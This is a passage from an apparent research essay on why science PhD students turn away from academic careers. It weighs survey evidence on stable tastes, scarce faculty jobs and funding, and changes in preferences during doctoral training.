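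It also shows why a market premium is a poor guide to what most scientists want, since the premium can change with the number of jobs even when tastes stay the same. Suppose there are 100 equally able scientists, of whom 40 don't care about publishing and 60 would want $15,000 to give it up. If firms have 30 jobs without publishing, they can fill them all without paying a premium, even though most scientists value publishing. If they have 50 such jobs, they need at least ten people from the larger group and must offer those people $15,000 more. Firms that pay everyone in the same job equally then pay $15,000 extra to 40 people who would have taken the job without it.

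Students who rated their own ability highly and those at top universities put a higher price on publishing. But *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011), which used an earlier survey of 1,400 life scientists, found that abler students expected higher pay whether or not they could publish, so letting them publish would not make them cheaper to hire than other scientists. This is compatible with Stern's result, because an able scientist may accept less money from a firm that allows publishing than from one that forbids it, and still cost more than a less able colleague at either.

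The price of publishing is also an imperfect measure of taste. Students wanted to publish for several reasons, including recognition from peers, the chance to advance science and the prospect of moving to a better-paid job. Someone who gives up $5,000 now for a publication record that will raise their salary later has made a financial investment. Sauermann and Roach note in *The Price of Silence* that scientists who "pay" to publish for this reason may demand higher wages later or leave. A high price therefore does not always mean that a student loves open science or would be happier in a university.

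### Whether tastes predict the jobs people take

Scientists' tastes may also adapt to their jobs. Sauermann and Stephan (2011), in *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science*, contrast two reasons why academics might value freedom more than industrial scientists do. People who want freedom may choose academia, or people who work in companies may come to care less about it. Either could produce the differences in the table above, because the scientists rated job features after they had started their jobs, some of them decades into a career.

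Asking people before they start work removes this problem. In *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?*, Roach and Sauermann (2022) followed 2,394 PhDs from 39 American universities into research and development jobs in industry. They had asked about career preferences during the PhD, up to three years before the first industry job, and tracked where people went through follow-up surveys and LinkedIn profiles. Students who had preferred startups were more likely to work in one, although starting pay was about 17% lower than at established firms.

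The pay gap was largest among the ablest people, as measured by the ranking of their university department, so weaker candidates do not explain the lower pay. The gap lasted for several years. Data on applications and offers showed that students applied to startups based on their preferences, and that startups then chose among the applicants by ability. A student who prefers startups may therefore apply to one without ending up there.

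That study compares two kinds of company, but it shows that preferences stated in a survey can predict choices that require giving something up. The same researchers, Roach and Sauermann, have since applied the method to the choice between academia and industry in *Academia or Industry?* (2024), a preliminary draft. They surveyed more than 3,000 people during their PhDs and again once they had full-time jobs. Career preferences stated before graduation explained whether graduates went into industry or a tenure-track post, while ability did not. Among those who stayed in academia, ability strongly predicted who got a tenure-track post rather than another research or teaching job.

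This counts against the common view that the best students become professors and the rest settle for industry, but it may understate the role of ability. If weaker students realise that they are unlikely to get a faculty job and stop wanting one, their low ability will appear in the data as a preference for industry. A regression that includes both preferences and ability will then attribute this effect of ability to preferences.

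The timing also limits what both studies can show about tastes held from the start. Employment cannot have created a preference that a student stated three years before a first job. But students are often well into the PhD at that point, so they may have arrived with the preference or acquired it in graduate school.

Retrospective surveys appear to cover an earlier period, but their evidence is weaker. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience*, neuroscientists reported their current jobs, what they valued in a career and how interested they had been in various careers when they started the PhD. Those who prioritized pay or varied work were less likely to be in academia. Among those outside academia, people with a strong interest in research were more likely to be in research jobs than in fields such as science policy or communication. People who had stayed in academia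 were more accepting of its structure, including promotion and tenure.

All of these answers came from a single survey in 2017, after the respondents knew how their careers had turned out. Someone who failed to get a faculty post may have later decided that tenure was never appealing, and someone who got one may have come to accept the system. People can also remember their early interests as closer to their present views than they were, which would make a career in industry look like the result of a lifelong taste. This bias is less likely to explain the survey's description of academia as a default path, because people who had left would have had to exaggerate their early interest in the career they abandoned.

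### Why a quarter of students change their minds

The main objection to the sorting view is that a fixed taste cannot explain a change of preference. In the 2010 to 2013 panel, a quarter of students lost interest in academic research, even though the survey told them both times to ignore job availability. If their tastes had been fixed and they had known them, their ratings should have stayed the same apart from some noise. The view fits much better for the 70% of students who were either interested both times or uninterested both times.

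The students who would later lose interest in academia also looked much like the others early in the PhD. Among them, 87% found basic research interesting and 86% thought it important to choose their own projects, compared with 92% on both questions among those who would stay interested. These gaps are in the direction that sorting predicts, but they are far too small to identify in advance who would lose interest. Nearly identical shares of the two groups (78% and 79%) called financial income important. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that students who prefer industry care more about salary, although losing interest in academia is not the same as preferring industry.

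Defenders of the sorting view can reply that students had fixed tastes but did not yet know what they were. An undergraduate who has done well in courses may never have spent months on an experiment that doesn't work. After two years in a laboratory, they may realise that they dislike open-ended problems and always would have. On this account, students whose survey answers changed between 2010 and 2013 had guessed wrongly about their tastes the first time and knew them better the second.

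Students might also have known their own tastes but misjudged the job. For example, a student who values freedom might expect professors to have a lot of it, then see their supervisor spend most of the week on grant applications. The student should then rate the faculty career lower but value freedom as much as before. This account cannot explain the whole decline in the panel, because the students who lost interest also came to care less about basic research and research freedom. Either they had learned that their tastes were different from what they had thought, or their tastes had changed.

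The average rating of an academic career fell by more than half a point on the five-point scale. If students were discovering tastes they already held, and their early guesses about those tastes were right on average, the average rating should have stayed roughly level. Part of the reason it fell could be that people who overestimate how much they will enjoy research are more likely to start a PhD. Someone who would rate an academic career 3 but expects to rate it 4 may enrol, while someone who would rate it 4 but expects to rate it 3 may not. Even if guesses in the whole population were accurate on average, enrolled students' guesses would then be too high, and their ratings would fall as they learned what they liked.

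Self-discovery is therefore a coherent reply, but it is hard to test, because almost any change of preference can be redescribed as the discovery of an older one. If it is right, students who did a lot of research before the PhD should change their minds less, since they have less to learn, and changes should become rarer as students gain experience. The yearly interviews with biomedical students give some reason to doubt it. The average student changed career intention nearly three times before graduating, which is more switching back and forth than one would expect from someone gradually learning a fixed taste. But intentions also respond to job prospects and personal circumstances, so the interviews are not conclusive.

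A cleaner test would randomly assign similar students to different laboratories and compare their tastes several years later. If students were only discovering what they had always liked, the groups should have much the same mix of preferences once they had seen enough of research. The groups should still differ if the laboratories had changed the students' tastes.

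## The view that scarce jobs and funding drive students away

A student can also leave academia while still wanting to be a professor. On the scarcity view, students learn during the PhD that graduates far outnumber faculty posts and that research money is hard to win, so they give up a career they would otherwise have chosen. New faculty posts would bring back many students who left only because posts were scarce, but few who prefer industry.

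### Graduates and posts

The argument that scarce jobs drive students away starts with the number of PhD students each professor trains. Suppose a professor supervises ten PhD students over a career. If the number of professorships stays constant, only one of the ten can take the professor's place, and the other nine must find other work, however good they are.

American universities awarded 45,929 doctorates in science and engineering in 2024, 65% more than in 2004, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, which draws on a federal census of new PhDs. Over the same period, the share going into academia fell from 56% to 40% among graduates in all fields who had a definite job in the United States other than a postdoc. It fell from 73% to 39% in mathematics and statistics, and from 53% to 28% in computing. These figures don't prove that academic jobs became scarcer,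 because the share would also fall if more graduates preferred industry. They also cover every kind of academic job, so the share going into research professorships is smaller still.

Another 13,296 of the 2024 graduates had a postdoc lined up in the United States. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2026), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, found that the number of postdocs quadrupled between 1979 and 2023, growing faster than the number of faculty, while moves from postdocs into faculty jobs declined. They also found that a postdoc has limited economic returns outside academia.

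Britain had 110,455 doctoral students in 2024/25, over 10,000 more than in 2016/17. Its universities had 52,220 staff on research-only contracts, which Fawcett uses as a proxy for postdocs, and that number has barely grown since 2020. There are about two students for each of these researchers, but a student's chance of getting a research post also depends on how long people spend in each stage. If a PhD takes four years and the average researcher stays in post for three, about 28,000 students finish each year and about 17,000 research posts open up. Some of those posts go to people from abroad, and most are temporary.

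Recent hiring figures are mixed. The number of tenure-track faculty at American colleges rose by 7% in 2025, the largest increase since at least 2016, according to survey data in Higher Ed Dive. But the share of faculty in full-time tenured or tenure-track positions fell from 53% in 1987 to 32% in 2023. In psychology and related fields, tenure-track openings dropped about as sharply in 2025 as in the first hiring season of the pandemic, according to The Transmitter's *Securing the academic pipeline amid uncertain U.S. funding climate*.

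The Computing Research Association's survey *Faculty Growth & Attrition* found that 101 university computing units tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and filled 303 of the posts. The most common reason faculty or research posts went unfilled was that candidates turned down offers. So even when a field has more graduates than openings, some of the people its departments most want can choose to go elsewhere.

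The supply of graduates may eventually shrink. The number of students starting a full-time American doctorate in science, engineering or health fell by 9.9% in 2025, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). But total doctoral enrolment was stable, so students about to graduate will face as much competition as before.

Comparing all graduates with all posts overstates that competition, because many graduates don't want a faculty job. In the 2010–2013 panel, only 60% of students near the end of the PhD found a research professorship attractive. But scarcity may already have put off some of the other 40%. The researchers also asked students what they thought of the job market, which offers a way to check this.

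### What students came to expect

In both years, students estimated the probability that a PhD in their field could get a research faculty post after any postdocs, and the probability of getting a research job in an established firm. They also estimated how many years of postdoc work a faculty post requires and how much research funding is available to faculty.

| Expectation | Stayed interested in faculty research (2010 → 2013) | Lost interest (2010 → 2013) | Relative risk ratio for losing interest (95% interval) |
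|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a faculty post | 49% → 34% | 49% → 29% | 0.53 (0.23 to 1.24) |
| Chance of an industry research job | 63% → 58% | 64% → 60% | 2.00 (0.77 to 5.22) |
| Years of postdoc required | 2.76 → 3.11 | 2.97 → 3.28 | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) |
| Share who thought funding was readily available | 38% → 15% | 36% → 15% | 0.95 (0.79 to 1.13) |

Consistent with the scarcity view, students who lost interest in a faculty career had learned that posts were scarce, but so had those who stayed interested. Estimates of the chance of getting a faculty post fell by about 20 percentage points among those who lost interest and 16 among those who stayed interested, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). In 2013 the two groups' estimates were five percentage points apart, which was significant, so scarcity may have played some part. But that gap is small given that their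 average ratings of the career had moved more than two points apart on a five-point scale.

Expectations about postdocs and funding changed almost equally among students who still wanted to be professors and those who no longer did. Both groups came to expect about 0.3 more years of postdoc work. In both, the share who thought funding was readily available fell by more than half, leaving them equally pessimistic about grants.

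The last column of the table comes from a regression that also accounts for changes in work preferences and ability, as well as field, university and personal characteristics. The relative risk is the probability of losing interest divided by the probability of staying interested. A ratio below 1 means this relative risk falls as the expectation rises. All four intervals include 1, so none of these expectations is significantly linked to losing interest in this regression.

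### How much the null result rules out

A result can be non-significant because there is no effect or because the estimate is too imprecise to show one. The ratio of 0.53 for faculty posts looks large, but it describes a rise from 0 to 1, that is, from no chance of a post to certainty. (The variable must run from 0 to 1. If it were in percentage points, a 20-point fall would multiply the relative risk by more than 300,000.)

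A student whose estimate fell by 20 percentage points had a relative risk of losing interest about 14% higher than that of a similar student whose estimate did not change (0.53^−0.2 = 1.14). The 95% interval runs from 0.96 to 1.34, so there could be no true effect or an increase of about a third.

In the panel as a whole, 25% of students lost interest and 55% stayed interested. If the link is causal and every student's estimate fell by 20 points, a rough calculation suggests that about 23% would have lost interest without that fall, or 20% at the upper end of the interval. Growing pessimism about faculty jobs would then explain at most about a fifth of the loss.

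The true effect may be larger, because students' probability estimates are partly guesses, and this noise weakens the measured link. If half of the variation in the changes in these estimates were noise, the true effect would be about twice as large on a logarithmic scale. The upper limit for a 20-point fall would then be about 1.8 instead of 1.34, and 16% of students would have lost interest even without the fall. Even on these generous assumptions, most of the loss of interest has some other cause.

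A second regression used the change in each student's rating on the full five-point scale instead of sorting students into groups. The odds ratio for expected faculty jobs was 1.01 (interval 0.58 to 1.77), indicating almost no relationship.

Bad news might still affect lukewarm students more than committed ones. The researchers ran separate regressions for students who had called the faculty career "extremely attractive" in 2010 and those who had called it merely "attractive". Neither showed a significant link, but the samples were small (240 and 335 students). Among the lukewarm students, the confidence interval for a 20-point fall ranges from 13% lower odds of losing interest to 55% higher odds, so a moderate effect is possible.

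The survey also asked about the chances of "a PhD in your field", and students may rate their own chances quite differently. Changes in self-rated ability did predict who lost interest, so personal doubts may matter more than the state of the market.

The evidence on funding is a little less clear. In 2013, students who thought more funding was available rated the faculty career higher, but the link shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for work preferences and ability. If tight funding had made students care less about choosing their own projects, this adjustment would hide part of its effect. However, even without the adjustment, changes in students' expectations about funding did not predict which students lost interest in a faculty career.

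### The instruction to ignore job availability

The panel's question told students to put job availability aside, so worse job prospects alone should not have changed their ratings. This is a more basic reason to doubt that the panel refutes the scarcity view. The researchers present the weak link between job prospects and ratings partly as a check that the wording worked.

The scarcity view claims both that scarcity changes where students go and that the students who leave would otherwise want an academic career. The panel cannot test the first claim, but it is strong evidence against the second for the quarter of students who lost interest in a faculty career. Two-thirds of them rated that career unattractive or extremely unattractive even with job availability set aside, so more faculty jobs alone would probably not bring many of them back.

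By contrast, many of the 60% who were still interested in 2013 probably ended up elsewhere for lack of a job, since they put the chance of a faculty post at about one in three. The panel ended before this would have happened.

If students had instead lost interest in a job because they did not expect to get it, those whose expectations fell most should have lowered their ratings of it most. The regressions showed almost no sign of this, in line with the randomised test on chemistry students.

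### A funding shock in 2025

Career intentions seem to react much more strongly to bad news. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus*, report the results of their March 2025 survey of American PhD students and postdocs in biomedicine. Looking back six months, 66% of respondents said they had been likely to stay in academia, but only 44% still were, according to Harvard Gazette. (The paper's abstract has "barely half" for the later figure, but gives the same 22-point fall.)

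In the weeks before the survey, the White House froze nearly all federal grants and loans in a memo it later rescinded. Agarwal recounts in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* that federal agencies had also begun to cancel research grants, lay off staff and cap the overheads they pay to universities. The share of respondents who expected to stay in the United States also fell, from 93% to 72%, and the share who were satisfied or neutral about having pursued a PhD fell from 92% to 76%.

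The exact size of these falls is uncertain. The researchers contacted more than 13,000 people and about 7% responded, and those most alarmed by the cuts may have been the most likely to reply. Respondents may also have remembered the previous autumn as better than it was. About a quarter had answered the question about satisfaction before the end of 2024, and their earlier answers showed no sign of this bias. The researchers had no such check for the question about staying in academia.

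Still, ordinary training would hardly produce a fall this large in six months. In the panel, the share of students who found academic research attractive fell 20 points over three years. The 2025 survey is therefore good evidence that a funding shock can change plans quickly, though Sadun acknowledges that people don't always follow through on them.

### Why intentions can fall when preferences do not

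The two studies are compatible because, as in the choice model, each student has minimum odds at which an academic career is worth attempting. Suppose 100 students all find a professorship attractive, and 66 of them would try for one at odds of one in three. If the odds drop to one in five, and 22 of the 66 need at least one in four, only 44 still intend to try. All 100 would still call the job attractive if asked to ignore availability. How far intentions fall depends on how many students are close to their minimum.

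If scarce jobs and funding drove students away in 2025, their intentions to pursue academic careers should recover when funding does, except among people who have settled into other careers. Students who had lost interest in research would be less likely to return. But Azoulay and colleagues did not ask how attractive an academic career would be if jobs were available, so their survey cannot show that preferences held steady. The cuts may also have weakened students' preference for academia, since scarce grants make a professor's job less pleasant.

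Other surveys also find that people doubt their future in academia while still wanting to work there. The Australian Academy of Science's *EMCR 2025 Survey Report* (2026) covers 334 early- and mid-career researchers. An academic career was still their most common goal, but 38% were considering leaving because of funding or job insecurity. Times Higher Education's *Physics postdocs ‘losing faith in UK careers’ after STFC cuts* (2026) reports on a survey of 457 early-career researchers after cuts to physics funding in Britain. Only 8% of those in particle physics, astrophysics and nuclear science would advise others to pursue a career in UK academia. Neither survey measured how many people left.

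Some people stay interested in academic work long after leaving academia. In an essay in The Transmitter, a laboratory head describes several former trainees who have industry careers but still work part-time in the lab. One of them, a data science manager at a large firm, publishes first-author papers every year in their spare time. The laboratory head also describes waiting out the 2008 financial crisis by staying on as a postdoc and applying for faculty jobs a few years later. Scarcity can delay an academic career without ending it, although the laboratory head doubts that today's postdoc funding would allow the same wait.

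### The reasons students give

*Nature*'s 2025 survey of PhD students asked those who did not rank academia first why it appealed to them less. Of these 1,833 students, 50% called the funding climate discouraging and 45% said that academia was too competitive or had too few jobs. Salary was also among the top three reasons. The answers varied considerably between the countries that Powell compares:

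| Reason | All | US | UK | Germany | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging funding climate | 50% | 66% | 62% | 58% | 40% | 33% |
| Too competitive or too few jobs | 45% | 52% | 48% | 55% | 33% | 49% |

American students were twice as likely as Chinese students to mention funding, but only slightly more likely to mention competition or a lack of jobs, so funding and jobs are partly separate complaints. The survey took place a few months after the federal cuts began, which may explain why so many American students mentioned funding.

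According to the website Dementia Researcher, only 24% of the UK students who did not put academia first said it was less appealing because they were not interested in an academic research career. The site suggests that many researchers are reacting to insecurity and working conditions rather than rejecting research itself. This seems right, but working conditions are a separate problem from scarce jobs and funding. Almost half of these students mentioned salaries and a similar share mentioned work-life balance, both of which would still be problems for someone with a guaranteed professorship.

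The shortage of academic jobs is the reason that fits the scarcity view most directly, and about 22% of all respondents to the worldwide survey gave it. It may have been decisive for some of them, but students could give several reasons, and *Nature* did not ask whether they would have put academia first if jobs had been plentiful. Students who had always preferred industry could also truthfully have cited the shortage.

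## The view that doctoral training changes what students want

Years of doing research and watching professors at work may change what doctoral students want from a job. A new student may picture a professor as someone who follows their curiosity. By the fourth year, the same student has seen their supervisor manage a laboratory and worry about publication counts while students and postdocs do the experiments. They may also have found that freedom includes having to decide when to give up on a failing project. On this view, v falls during the PhD and would do so even if every graduate could have a faculty post.

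The 2010–2013 panel offers the best support for this explanation. Students who lost interest in academic research had started with much the same tastes as those who stayed interested. They became only slightly more pessimistic about jobs, but their answers about the work itself changed a great deal.

Many students also find that the PhD is not what they expected. In *Nature*'s 2025 survey, about a third of American students disagreed that their PhD matched their expectations. Powell reports that the share was 42% among those who spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor and 26% among the rest. Nearly half spent less than an hour, so students probably learn about academic life as much from their own research and other students as from watching a professor. According to *Navigating the path to a biomedical science career*, many students change their career preference in the third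 year of graduate school, as they begin to struggle with an academia that differs from what they expected. The third year fell between the panel's two waves.

### Tasks and job attributes

In both waves, the researchers asked students how interesting they would find various kinds of work in the future and how important various features would be in an ideal job. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale.

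| Preference | Stayed interested in faculty research (2010 → 2013) | Lost interest (2010 → 2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research is interesting | 92% → 92% | 87% → 53% |
| Applied research is interesting | 93% → 93% | 94% → 84% |
| Commercialising research is interesting | 42% → 38% | 44% → 55% |
| Freedom to choose projects is important | 92% → 88% | 86% → 61% |
| Financial income is important | 79% → 80% | 78% → 80% |

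Students who lost interest in the faculty career lost interest most sharply in basic research and the freedom to choose projects, the two items most typical of academia. Their interest in applied research also fell, so some of them seem to have tired of research in general. Their interest in commercialisation rose, though, so they had not become negative about everything. Students who stayed interested in the faculty career changed little, except that they valued freedom slightly less.

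The importance students placed on money hardly changed in either group, so caring more about pay does not explain why students lost interest in academia.

Changing tastes also leave much of the loss of interest in faculty careers unexplained. Of the students who no longer wanted a faculty career, 53% still found basic research interesting and 61% still thought it important to choose their own projects. At least 14% must have held both views, and the figure would be about a third if the two answers were unrelated. These students had lost interest in the job even though they still valued what academia is supposed to offer. The researchers acknowledge that students may have had reasons the survey did not cover.

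### What the regression ratios mean

The regression that showed no clear effect of job prospects also included these preferences. Of the students who started out interested in a faculty career, 31% lost interest. The next table shows roughly how the chance of losing interest would differ for a student at that average if one answer had changed by one point and everything else in the regression had stayed the same.

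| Change between 2010 and 2013 | Relative risk of losing interest multiplied by (95% interval) | Chance of losing interest, starting from 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in basic research falls by one point | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 49% |
| Importance of freedom falls by one point | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) | 40% |
| Interest in applied research falls by one point | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.6) | 36% |
| Interest in commercialisation rises by one point | 1.2 (0.98 to 1.4) | 35% |
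| Importance of income rises by one point | 1.03 (0.75 to 1.4) | 32% |
| Self-rated ability falls by one point out of ten | 1.2 (1.1 to 1.4) | 35% |
| One publication fewer | 1.05 (0.94 to 1.2) | 32% |

Only the results for basic research, freedom and self-rated ability are statistically significant. The result for basic research is by far the largest. A two-point fall in that measure would raise the chance to about 67%, compared with about 34% for a 20-point fall in the expected chance of a faculty post.

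The result is strong partly because the two questions overlap. Basic research is a large part of many professors' work, so a student who loses interest in it will almost automatically lose interest in becoming a professor. The finding shows which part of the job students turned against, but not why.

The pattern also varies by field. Using changes on the full five-point scale, the researchers found that students' interest in basic research and their rating of the faculty career moved together in the life sciences, physics and engineering. Changes in the importance students placed on freedom were linked to changes in that rating in the life sciences and engineering but not in physics, and changes in interest in commercialisation were linked to it only in engineering. The physics and engineering samples had fewer than 200 students each, and the researchers urge caution.

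In other regressions, run separately for each year, one extra point of interest in basic research multiplied the odds of a higher rating for the faculty career by 2.7 in 2010 and 2.5 in 2013. For the importance of freedom, the figures were 2.1 and 2.2. Students therefore seem to have connected their tastes with the job in much the same way in both years.

There is some evidence against the idea that students had misjudged the job rather than themselves. Students who valued freedom were still much keener on academia than everyone else, and that gap should have shrunk if they had learned that professors have little freedom. Students with an academic parent, who presumably knew more about the job beforehand, were also about as likely to lose interest as other students (a ratio of 1.01). But that estimate is imprecise (the interval is 0.63 to 1.62), and students may have learned about drawbacks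 unrelated to freedom, such as time spent on administration.

In the 2013 regression, students who rated income one point more important had about a third lower odds of giving the faculty career a higher rating. In 2010, the link was weaker and not significant. This is compatible with the flat figures for the importance of income, because a student who has always cared about money may rate academia lower after finding out what companies pay. That explanation is closer to the sorting view than to a change in taste. But the difference between the two years was not quite significant (p = 0.08), so the link may already have existed in 2010.

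### Ability and publications

Students also rated their research ability relative to their peers, from 0 (among the least skilled) to 10 (among the most skilled), with 5 as average. Most students grew more confident. The average rating rose from 6.39 to 6.98 among those who stayed interested in a faculty career, but remained at 6.0 among those who lost interest.

Publication counts rose in both groups, from 0.96 to 2.72 among those who stayed interested and from 0.80 to 2.29 among those who lost interest. The increases did not differ significantly, and changes in publications did not predict who lost interest, even when the researchers left self-rated ability out of the regression. In 2013, the correlation between publications and self-rated ability was only 0.21. Students may judge themselves more by a supervisor's comments or by comparison with others in the lab than by their publications.

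Ability seems to play a modest role. The changes in the two groups' self-ratings differed by 0.6 points, which corresponds to about a 12% higher relative risk of losing interest. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because students who no longer want to be professors may put less effort into research and think less of their results.

In the simple model, doubts about ability lower p, the chance of getting a faculty job, which the survey question told students to ignore. They can also lower v, because a professor who struggles to win grants and publish will enjoy the job less and may not get tenure. Self-rated ability predicted the faculty rating more strongly in 2013 than in 2010, and the researchers suggest that students had learned how much academic success depends on ability. Alternatively, students may find it easier to ignore a shortage of jobs than their own doubts.

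### Discovery, change or playing down

There are at least three ways to read these results. Students may discover tastes they always had. Their tastes may change, for example because years of slow progress wear out their liking for open-ended problems. Or they may give up on academia for another reason, such as a partner's job, and then play down basic research and freedom because they no longer expect to have them. The researchers say they cannot rule out this kind of reverse causation.

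The survey asked students to rate kinds of work "thinking about the future", so those who had already decided to join a company may have rated basic research as less interesting only because they no longer expected to do it. The question about freedom is less prone to this problem because it asked about an ideal job, and the share of students who called freedom important still fell by 25 percentage points.

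Two other results make it unlikely that the whole change comes from students playing down their interests. Students justifying a move to industry would probably say that money had become more important to them, but those who lost interest in academia barely raised their ratings of it. They would also have little reason to play down their interest in applied research, which companies do, yet that interest fell by ten points. Neither result is decisive, because most of these students already called income important and not all of them were heading for industry.

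Students who had come to think more about their future careers were more likely to lose interest in academia. This fits self-discovery, since many may have enrolled without considering the alternatives. But the causation could run the other way, because students who lose interest in academia have more reason to think about careers.

Better data could separate the three explanations:

| Evidence | Students discover fixed tastes | Training changes tastes | Students play down a career they have given up |
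|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys every few months | Interest in basic research falls before career plans change | Interest in basic research falls before career plans change | Career plans change first |
| Random assignment to laboratories | Tastes end up much the same across labs | Tastes differ between labs | Tastes differ only where career plans do |
| An outside event that forces students to change plans | Tastes stay the same | Tastes stay the same at first | Interest in basic research falls soon afterwards |
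| Surveys years after the PhD | Tastes stay at their new level | Tastes may drift back | Tastes come to match the new career |

Frequent surveys would cost the least of these, but they could not show whether students' tastes had changed or students had only discovered what they already preferred. The American funding cuts of 2025 were close to the outside event required. Researchers could compare students whose grants the government cancelled with similar students who kept theirs, and see whether interest in basic research fell among those who had to change their plans. The randomised test on chemistry students found no sign that they played down the appeal of a career option, but they had not had to give anything up.

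Even if students' tastes really changed, doctoral training might not be the cause. The panel did not include people of the same age who had taken jobs instead of starting a PhD, whose interest in basic research may also have fallen. Growing older probably does not fully explain the change, because the students who stayed interested in academia aged just as much and changed little. Marrying or having children between the waves did not significantly predict a loss of interest either, although few students can have had children in that time and the estimate is imprecise.

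### What supervisors encourage

If doctoral training turns students away from academia, it does so even though supervisors encourage them to stay. Sauermann and Roach asked students in 2010 how far their lab or department encouraged various careers, and academic research was by far the career most often "strongly encouraged". This was true even in chemistry, where many students want to work in industry. Encouragement was especially strong in the life sciences, although only about 14% of biology PhDs held tenure-track posts five to six years after graduating, compared with 23% in chemistry.

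Few students said their lab discouraged other careers. Many said it neither encouraged nor discouraged them, which could mean that the supervisor was neutral or that the subject never came up.

Encouragement from labs may slow the decline. Roach (2017), in *Encouraging entrepreneurship in university labs*, analysed 6,840 students from the same 2010 survey. Students who said their lab encouraged academic careers had about 28% higher odds of finding such a career attractive, after he accounted for their type of research and any earlier interest in startups. But students who had wanted an academic career before the PhD were also more likely to report this encouragement, perhaps because they chose such labs or noticed the encouragement more.

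Students may also overestimate how much their supervisors want them to stay in academia. *The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics* surveyed 195 students and 272 faculty members at two University of California campuses. Of the students who answered the question, 79% thought their supervisor would most like them to take a research-focused academic job, though only 34% of students ranked such a job first themselves. Faculty did prefer research careers for students in general, but said their preferences for particular students closely matched what each student wanted.

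These surveys did not match students with their own supervisors, and faculty may have described themselves as more accommodating than they are. A lack of open conversation could also produce the gap. Students rated their comfort discussing research careers with their supervisor at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for jobs outside academia. One student expected their supervisor to be disappointed because the student "would not carry on their academic lineage".

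*Nature*'s 2025 survey suggests that supervisors are more open to careers outside academia than they are helpful to students looking for one. The American figures come from Powell and the British ones from Fawcett.

| Students who agree that their supervisor… | US (568 students) | UK (201 students) |
|---|---|---|
| is open to their pursuing a career outside academia | 74% | Over half |
| makes time for frank conversations about their career | 58% | 42% |
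| has encouraged them to attend career training and events | 57% | 52% |
| has useful advice for careers outside academia | 38% | 27% |

Only 10% of the British students said that their supervisor was not open to a career outside academia, while 19% were neutral and 16% were unsure. Some of these students had probably never raised the subject. The results were similar in 2019, when the question was about departments rather than supervisors. That year, 56% of British students called their department open to such careers and 26% said it had useful advice.

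This lack of advice could make academia less attractive by comparison. Students see the drawbacks of academic work every day but may know little about those of industry, so a student could come to prefer industry without any change in taste. However, the lack of advice would not directly explain why students rate the faculty career itself lower.

### Good advice and a sense of belonging

Students who get on well with their supervisor and department tend to be more interested in academic careers, but it is hard to know which comes first. In the 2017 survey of 1,479 neuroscience PhDs, those who had found their supervisor's career advice more helpful were more interested in a research faculty post at the end of the PhD. The helpfulness of the advice accounted for 4.5% of the variation in this interest and was the only sizeable predictor apart from initial interest. Those who had found the advice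 less helpful tended to become more interested in science careers outside research, such as policy and communication.

A supervisor's good advice may keep students in academia. But most supervisors know academia best, so their advice will seem more useful to students who want to stay there than to those who want to leave. People who had left may also have remembered their supervisors less kindly.

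Students' initial interest in a research faculty post accounted for only 17% of the variation in their interest at the end of the PhD, compared with 42% for teaching posts. This suggests that training influences students' interest in academic research more than their interest in teaching. Part of the difference may arise because most students start out keen on academic research, so their initial interest varies less and can explain less of the later variation.

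More support from faculty at other institutions was associated with rising interest in academic research among women from underrepresented minorities and falling interest among men from those minorities. There was no relationship among white and Asian respondents. Women rated their relationship with their PhD supervisor lower than men did and were less confident in their potential as independent researchers, which may help explain why their interest in academia fell faster in this survey.

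These results complicate the idea that productive, well-mentored minority scientists "will naturally choose faculty careers", a phrase that Science Careers (2015) quotes from Gibbs and colleagues. Good mentoring may help a student see more clearly that they want a different career.

Students who want research-focused academic jobs also report a stronger sense of belonging in their department. At the two Californian campuses, students who ranked these jobs first scored 5.1 out of 7 for belonging, against 4.6 for those who preferred to leave academia and 4.3 for those who preferred teaching. Belonging may make students want to stay, or they may feel they belong because they already want the kind of career the faculty have.

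Li and Jiang (2025), in *How Environment, Cognition, and Behavior Shape Doctoral Students’ Academic Career Intentions*, found similar links among 1,322 doctoral students in China. Students with supportive supervisors and a good departmental atmosphere tended to have stronger academic career intentions, even after Li and Jiang accounted for academic interest and confidence in research ability. Academic interest was strongly linked to these intentions, especially in fundamental disciplines such as science and philosophy. Publications and time spent on research added very little, raising the share of variation in intentions explained from 1.8% to just under 3%.

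This was a single survey, so it cannot show whether supportive departments raised students' interest. It also measured that interest by agreement with the statement "I hope to engage in research-related professions", which a student planning to do research at a company could endorse.

### Taking after a supervisor or choosing a similar one

Students often resemble their supervisors in what they want from a career, either because supervisors influence them or because students choose supervisors who already share their outlook. Most research on this concerns entrepreneurship, on which labs differ more openly than on academic careers. In Roach's data, 35% of students said their lab encouraged work in startups, 7% said it discouraged it, and 58% said it did neither. Even neighbouring universities differed, with 41% of neuroscience students at MIT reporting encouragement, compared with 16% at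 Harvard.

Students in labs that encouraged startups had 87% higher odds of finding a startup career attractive. Once Roach accounted for students' interest in startups before the PhD and the type of research they did, the figure fell to about 50%. Earlier interest was far more important, multiplying the odds by about nine. Much of the resemblance between students and labs therefore comes from what students brought with them, but some remains that may be the lab's influence. (Students reported their earlier interest during the PhD, so the lab may have coloured their memories, in which case this adjustment removes too much.)

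Graduates of such labs were also more likely to join a startup than an established firm. But they were no less interested in academic careers and no less likely to work in academia. Encouraging startups seems to affect which kind of company graduates join more than whether they leave academia.

Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) argue in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* that supervisors can have a lasting influence on a trainee's career. They note that people tend to choose each other on only the few traits that matter most for the relationship. A student may choose a supervisor because of a shared research topic without considering the supervisor's attitude to business. If the student later becomes an entrepreneur like the supervisor, the supervisor's influence is a more plausible explanation than it would be if the student had sought out an entrepreneur.

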